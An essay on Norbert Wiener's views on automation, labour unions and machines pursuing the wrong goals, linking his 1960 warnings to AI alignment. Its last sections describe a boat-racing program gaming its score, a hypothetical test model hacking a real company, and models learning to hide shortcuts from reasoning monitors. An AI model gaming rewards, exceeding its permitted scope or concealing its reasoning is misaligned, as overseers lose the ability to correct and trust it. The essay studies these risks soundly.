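Wiener thought trade unions would take the most interest in the automatic factory. By November 1947 he had talked to one or two senior figures in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of American unions. They were sympathetic, but agreed with him that union officials knew all about wages and working conditions and were unprepared for larger questions. In his memoir Wiener describes two early contacts, an adviser with little authority and a high official of the typographers' union, neither of whom would take his ideas to the members.

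In the spring of 1949, according to Noble, Philip Alger of General Electric asked Wiener for advice on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to control a motor. Wiener refused, and also turned down an invitation to lecture to the company's control engineers. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers, about a large corporation, probably General Electric, that had asked him whether to start making such devices.

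*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) reproduces the letter in which Wiener gave the union for free the advice he would not sell to the company. He advised that a manufacturer should build a small, inexpensive version of the control system in *Cybernetics*, with a fast computer connected to sensors and motors. A skilled person could adapt the machine to a different process by preparing a new tape, so one design would suit many industries and could be mass-produced. Wiener expected the machine to lead to a car assembly line without employees, and he did not want to be responsible for the resulting unemployment.

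Wiener offered to support Reuther in either of two courses, without payment. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour. Or Reuther could choose "complete suppression" of the ideas. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an employer with an honest and liberal labour policy, but he knew of none that was also strong enough to keep control of the invention.

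The plan for a union business has an economic weakness that Wiener did not discuss. Suppose a machine costs $20,000 to build and saves a factory $100,000 a year in wages. If the union were the only maker, it could charge several times the cost and pass the profit on to displaced workers. But Wiener expected other people to arrive at the same design, and once they did, competition would push the price down towards $20,000. Most of the savings would then go to the factories and their customers. To help labour much, the union would have needed a patent or a long head start, or to own the factories too.

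Wiener described Reuther as friendly. The two men were in touch repeatedly, and Reuther was willing to publicise Wiener's ideas in the union's journals. Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists a folder of their correspondence from 1949 to 1952. Early in the Korean War, in a letter that Noble quotes, Wiener warned Reuther that certain businessmen and soldiers welcomed preparations for war as a chance to get rid of the unions.

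The union adopted neither course. It bargained over the consequences of automation instead of going into making control computers. In 1955 it demanded a guaranteed year's pay from Ford and settled for company payments on top of state unemployment benefits. Businessmen disputed the danger. According to Time's *The Full Measure*, Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, called fears of automation "just plain silly" and said that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79 percent in the 1940s despite dial telephones. Reuther had his own reasons to worry about machines in car plants, so it is hard to say how much Wiener influenced him.

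### Suppression or publicity

Wiener explained in the introduction to *Cybernetics* why he did not keep quiet. The founders of the new science, he wrote, could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". They could not suppress it, because the ideas belonged to the age, and if they tried, its development would fall to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". The best they could do was make sure a large public understood the work and confine their own research to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Wiener later worked on an artificial lung that the patient's nervous system would control and, as Bynum also recounts, on a glove that let deaf people feel speech.

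The premise that others would have the same ideas is well supported, since Kolmogorov and Shannon had both reached parts of the theory. The writers Brown and Leaver were urging managers to build automatic factories in 1946, two years before *Cybernetics* came out. Wiener's refusal to advise General Electric did not stop computer control. Noble reports that by 1959 a digital computer was controlling production at Texaco's Port Arthur refinery.

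But even if an idea is bound to appear eventually, silence might delay it, and Wiener had reason to value delay because he feared sudden displacement of workers much more than gradual displacement. One man's silence would probably have gained very little time, though. The worst engineers would not necessarily have taken his place either, since some of the others were presumably as scrupulous as he was. Wiener argued more convincingly in his memoir that if he had suppressed every word, other people would have published the same work, very possibly with less emphasis on its social dangers.

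Publicity also had drawbacks. Manufacturers as well as workers could learn from a book that explained how to build an automatic factory, and General Electric approached Wiener within months of its publication. He also couldn't keep his research entirely away from weapons, because his thesis was that one theory covered nerves and machines. When he lectured on prediction at Princeton, he knew that the material had military uses, and relied on its abstractness and on "the natural inertia of many of my colleagues". The paper he had refused to give the missile designer was probably his wartime report on prediction, which came out as a book in 1949.

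Oddly, then, he told Reuther in the same year that suppression might be right. A car workers' union, unlike a lone scientist, could keep the new machines out of factories by striking or pressing for a law against them, even if every engineer knew how to build them. But Wiener wrote of suppressing the ideas, which no union could do, and he warned in the same letter that they were "very much in the air". He most likely wanted to leave the decision to the people whose jobs were at stake, and was promising to support them even in a course he expected to fail.

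### Why cybernetics could not steer society

Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, the anthropologists from the Macy conferences, urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to applying cybernetics to social and economic problems. He agreed that communication and feedback hold societies together, and he shared their sense of urgency, but he thought they expected far too much.

One of his reasons was statistical. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent cases, so halving it takes four times as many. An economist with 25 yearly figures on the steel industry would need about 100 to halve the error. But over 100 years, an invention like the Bessemer process is likely to change the industry so much that the early and late figures are no longer comparable. Wiener made the same point about rubber before and after the spread of the car.

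He also thought social scientists were too close to what they studied. An astronomer cannot disturb the stars, and a physicist usually measures the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles. But an anthropologist changes a village by asking questions there, and an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it. Wiener therefore expected that the social sciences would never be accurate to more than "a very few decimal places", and that much would have to be left to the historian's narrative.

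Researchers can reduce these difficulties. They can often study many cases at once instead of waiting for a long series, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with payroll records, though this may still leave the cause uncertain. Disturbing a system can also be a good way to learn about it. In the 1961 preface, Wiener himself described feeding random noise into an unknown circuit to find out how it behaves.

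Steering a system takes less knowledge than predicting it. A ship's steering engine overcomes friction that nobody has measured, and unemployment insurance pays out more in a slump even if no one forecast it. So Wiener's doubts about prediction do not rule out social policies that work by feedback, though such policies may still act too late and overshoot.

Wiener's objection about power is harder to answer. Even an excellent science of society would need people to apply it, and he saw nothing to stop "ruthless power" from returning to those who wanted it most. He compared his hopeful friends to mice who agree that somebody should put a bell on the cat.

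This is largely why he ended the introduction so gloomily. Some people hoped that cybernetics would improve our understanding of society enough to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power, and he called that "a very slight hope". The benefit depended on social sciences he considered weak, whereas engineers already knew how to build the machines that were all the harm required. By 1956 he was more cheerful. At a meeting of mechanical engineers in December 1952, he had heard hard-boiled administrators talk about leisure in a way that reminded him of William Morris, the Victorian socialist and designer. In his memoir Wiener was proud of having helped prepare both labour and management for the automatic factory, though he still thought that displacing workers suddenly and without compensation would be catastrophic.

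## Machines that take their orders literally or act too fast to stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers often quote Wiener, usually for his warning about machines that pursue the wrong goal rather than for what he wrote about jobs. He developed that warning between 1950 and 1964. It is not in the 1948 *Cybernetics*, where only two passages come close to it.

### Butler and the chess machine in 1948

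One of the two is a single sentence about Samuel Butler, the English novelist who imagined machines coming to dominate people in *Erewhon* (1872). Wiener wrote that automatic control turned this fantasy into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". He next discussed slave labour and wages, so the dominance he had in mind was economic, and he did not mention machines acting against anyone's wishes.

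The other passage is a note at the end of Chapter VIII, where Wiener asked whether anyone could build a chess-playing machine, and whether the ability to play marks an essential difference between machines and minds. A perfect player was out of reach, and a machine that merely obeyed the rules would be no harder to build than a set of railway signals. Wiener proposed a machine in between, which would try out all its legal moves and all the replies, two or three moves ahead, and give each resulting position a value. Checkmating the opponent would have the highest value and being checkmated the lowest, with captures and checks in between. The machine would then pick the move whose worst possible outcome had the highest value.

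Suppose the machine has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Move A leads to a position worth 5 or one worth −3, and move B to a position worth 1 or 2. Move A could turn out better, but its worst case is −3 and B's is 1, so the machine plays B. Wiener thought such a machine would lose to any careful and proficient player but might still be "as good a player as the vast majority of the human race". The note contains no warning. The designer chooses the values and how many moves ahead the machine looks, and the machine never changes them.

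### The governing machine and the monkey's paw

The warning began with a review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. The reviewer, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle, imagined a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) that would collect statistics on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move, as if politics were a game. Wiener quoted Dubarle at length in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He also reported Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations.

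Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use a governing machine to control everybody else. He did not expect the machine itself to seize power, because it was far too crude. He also took back some of what he had written about Butler, whose statements he now called "incisive figures of speech".

The same chapter uses W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a dried paw grants its owner three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is offering £200 in consolation. (Wiener misremembered the sum as £100 in 1954 and later corrected it.) Wiener used the story to argue that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", meaning knowledge of what their purposes should be.

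In 1954 Wiener likened the monkey's paw only to machines that cannot learn. He called them "completely literal-minded" and said people must examine such a machine's rules before relying on it. He likened a machine that learns to the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who comes out of his bottle intending to kill the man who freed him. Nothing obliges such a machine to make the decisions its owners would have made. By 1961 he was calling learning machines literal-minded as well.

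### The program that beat its programmer

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had by then written a program that learned to play checkers, the game known in Britain as draughts. It scores a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), gave 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose that one move leads to a position with 2 points for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces, and another to a position with 1, 3 and 2:

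| Weights | First move | Second move | Program plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:3:2 | 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 | 10 + 9 + 4 = 23 | First |
| 9:4:4 | 18 + 4 + 4 = 26 | 9 + 12 + 8 = 29 | Second |

A program with fixed weights always plays the same way, so a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning program stops from time to time and reviews its recorded games. As Wiener described the method, it counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as perhaps ½, and looks for the weights that make its scores agree best with the results. If high mobility turned up mostly in games that it won, mobility gets more weight. Wiener's description simplifies what Samuel did. In Samuel's 1959 paper, the program also corrected its weights during play by comparing its score for a position with the score it got from looking further ahead.

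After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert, though, and after some instruction and practice he could beat it again. The program was also bad at finishing off an opponent, because it used the same weights even when the board was nearly empty. But Wiener's argument only required that the program had beaten its author for a while. Samuel had chosen the features and the method of learning, and if he had also foreseen how the program would play as a result, he should have had no trouble winning.

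Wiener's friends expected machines to reach master level at chess within 10 to 25 years. They were roughly right, since a machine called Belle earned the US title of master in 1983. They also expected people to then lose interest in chess, which has not happened.

### Why an off switch may not be enough

In the 1961 chapter on learning machines, Wiener wrote that he had heard "again and again" that these machines cannot be a new danger because we can always turn them off. He replied that we can turn a machine off in time only if we know that the danger point has come.

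Wiener's reasoning comes from his theory of feedback. An operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it means and act before the harm is done. If that takes ten minutes and the machine does its damage in one, a working off switch is useless. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared the operator to a patient with tabes dorsalis, who has the strength to stand but lacks the nerve signals needed to do so.

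Speed is one reason the signal may come too late. Another is that a learning machine works out much of its own policy, so its designer may not know what a particular action is for. Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but they might do so only long after it had finished the job.

His two examples don't support this equally well. In the 1960 article, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who finds out too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. At 10,000 bottles a day, he would have about 1.8 million unwanted bottles. The machine's speed and cleverness are hardly to blame, since the owner had six months to check his sales figures. The example shows that an off switch is useless without the information needed to decide when to use it, but it doesn't show whether machines will make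 that information hard to get.

Samuel's checkers program is a closer example. Wiener thought that its victories over Samuel already implied the danger. That inference is hasty, because a losing player can usually see that he is losing, and Samuel could have switched the program off at any time. But a weaker player often sees it only several moves after the mistake that lost him the game. The argument is therefore strong where the harm is irreversible and only a better player would recognise its early signs.

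Wiener favoured remedies such as slowing the machine down or making it wait for permission before doing anything irreversible. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also approved of fail-safe design, such as a pump that breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding. But engineers can design a safe failure only for a danger they have thought of, so he considered the technique necessary but not sufficient. Waiting for permission also gives up some of the speed that made the machine worth buying, and an owner with competitors will be tempted to skip that step.

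Wiener's argument does not require a machine that resists being turned off. He came nearest to that idea in a passage on slavery in the 1960 article. Wiener wrote that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. The comparison is weak because the Greeks had purposes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

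### Getting what you asked for

Wiener's other argument applies even to a machine that people understand fairly well. He thought it quite possible that the United States and the Soviet Union would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A learning machine needs experience, and enough experience of nuclear war would probably leave nobody alive. Its programmers would therefore have to train it on war games, whose rules define what counts as winning. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country.

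Suppose a war game gives one point for each enemy city destroyed and subtracts nothing for cities the player loses. A plan that destroys 40 enemy cities and loses 30 of the player's own earns 40 points, and a truce earns 0, so the machine chooses war. If the game also subtracts two points for each city the player loses, the same plan earns 40 − 60 = −20, and the machine chooses the truce. It calculates correctly both times, so an engineer checking it for malfunctions would find none.

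People can specify the wrong goal by leaving out something that seems too obvious to mention, as the father did with his son's life. A longer list of conditions may fix such an omission, but it will not help people who are mistaken about what they want. In 1961 Wiener warned that some people manage to "call destruction by the name of victory", and that a machine would not share the emotional compromises that let them do so.

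Wiener joined the two arguments in the best-known sentence of his 1960 article. He wrote that if we use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for us to interfere, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want. A badly chosen goal does limited harm if someone can see the trouble coming and stop it. Wiener explained in 1964 that people usually get away with vague wishes because they compare their progress with what they hoped for and can turn back. If all the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the designer has to foresee every step.

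As a partial solution, Wiener proposed that an expert translator correct a translating machine's exercises, as a schoolteacher does with pupils, because nobody could write down rules for a good translation. Developers now do something similar when they train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. They don't have to define a good answer, but the model learns to produce what the raters approve of, which may differ from what is true or useful.

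### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage in shortened form.

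This does not answer the argument about the switch, because people may be unable to foresee a machine's behaviour in time even when that behaviour comes from their own instructions. A person who tells a calculator to multiply two twenty-digit numbers has supplied everything that determines the answer but still does not know it. Similarly, Samuel's instructions determined how his program would adjust its weights, but he could not predict its play well enough to beat it.

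Samuel's reply nearly concedes the argument about goals. If a machine carries out what its programmer specified, it will also carry out a bad specification, and this is what goes wrong in "The Monkey's Paw". The paw has no purposes of its own either. Samuel's point does count against Butler's rebellious machines and Wiener's remarks about slaves, because in both the danger depends on the machine having aims that nobody gave it.

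Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener and described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". This was fair for the computers of 1981. But Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he thought computers would always be much less complex than brains, and that chips with a million circuit elements were now on the way. If so, one of Wiener's reasons for being calm no longer held.

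### What alignment researchers took from Wiener

Getting AI systems to act as people intend, or according to human values, is now called the alignment problem, and several works trace it to Wiener's 1960 article. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, begins its history of the field with that article. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) says Wiener had already described the problem, and adds that people can hardly state their values explicitly. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) pair his sentence about purposes with the AI researcher Stuart Russell's 2019 warning that we may inadvertently give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own".

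The comparison is accurate, but Gabriel and Ghazavi omit Wiener's clause about action "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) omits it too. Without that clause, the sentence can easily seem to be only about choosing goals. Wiener was also warning that a bad choice becomes a disaster when people can't intervene in time, so they could also reduce the danger by making sure they can.

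Wiener was vague about who "we" are in "the purpose which we really desire". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition of alignment does not say whose values a system should follow. The same objection applies to Wiener's phrase, since a factory owner and the workers he dismisses may desire different things. Wiener knew this, and had written in 1954 about small groups using machines to control everyone else, but he left it out of his 1960 argument.

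### The two arguments and current AI

The argument about the switch could apply to current AI in a security test. Suppose a developer tests how well a model can break into computers. The testers tell the model that its targets are simulated, but they mistakenly leave it connected to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's system.

The testers could stop the model at any moment, but they don't know that they should. However, the original fault is a human mistake in setting up the test, and isn't caused by the model's speed or skill. The case fits the argument about goals less neatly, because the model pursues its assigned task at the expense of things its developer cares about but is also acting on a false statement from the testers.

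Real examples support the argument about goals. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. A program that wins a war game on points has the same fault. The boat game shows that the problem exists, but a single example can't show that it is common.

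Training could also damage the signal that an operator needs to decide when to step in. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises a model whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. An operator who relied on the reasoning could not tell which had happened. Losing the signal this way would be more troubling than the delay Wiener mostly had in mind.

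"Literal-minded" is no longer a good description of how these systems interpret requests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* suggests that a machine might need a full model of human language and culture to grasp what people mean, and language models have gone a long way towards that. A current chatbot asked for help raising £200 will normally interpret the request as ruling out anyone's death. But training rewards whatever gets a high score from the person or program grading the answers, whether or not the developers meant to reward it, so the grading is still literal in the way Wiener feared.

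Even a flawless grader might not be enough. *Large Language Model Alignment* requires both a system's outer and inner objectives to match human values. The outer objective is the one developers train the system on, and the inner objective is the one it ends up pursuing, which may merely have correlated with high scores during training. "The Monkey's Paw" illustrates only a bad outer objective, because the paw delivers exactly what its owner requested. Wiener's 1954 genie, which learns and need not decide as its owner would, better illustrates a model that understands its instructions and still pursues something else.
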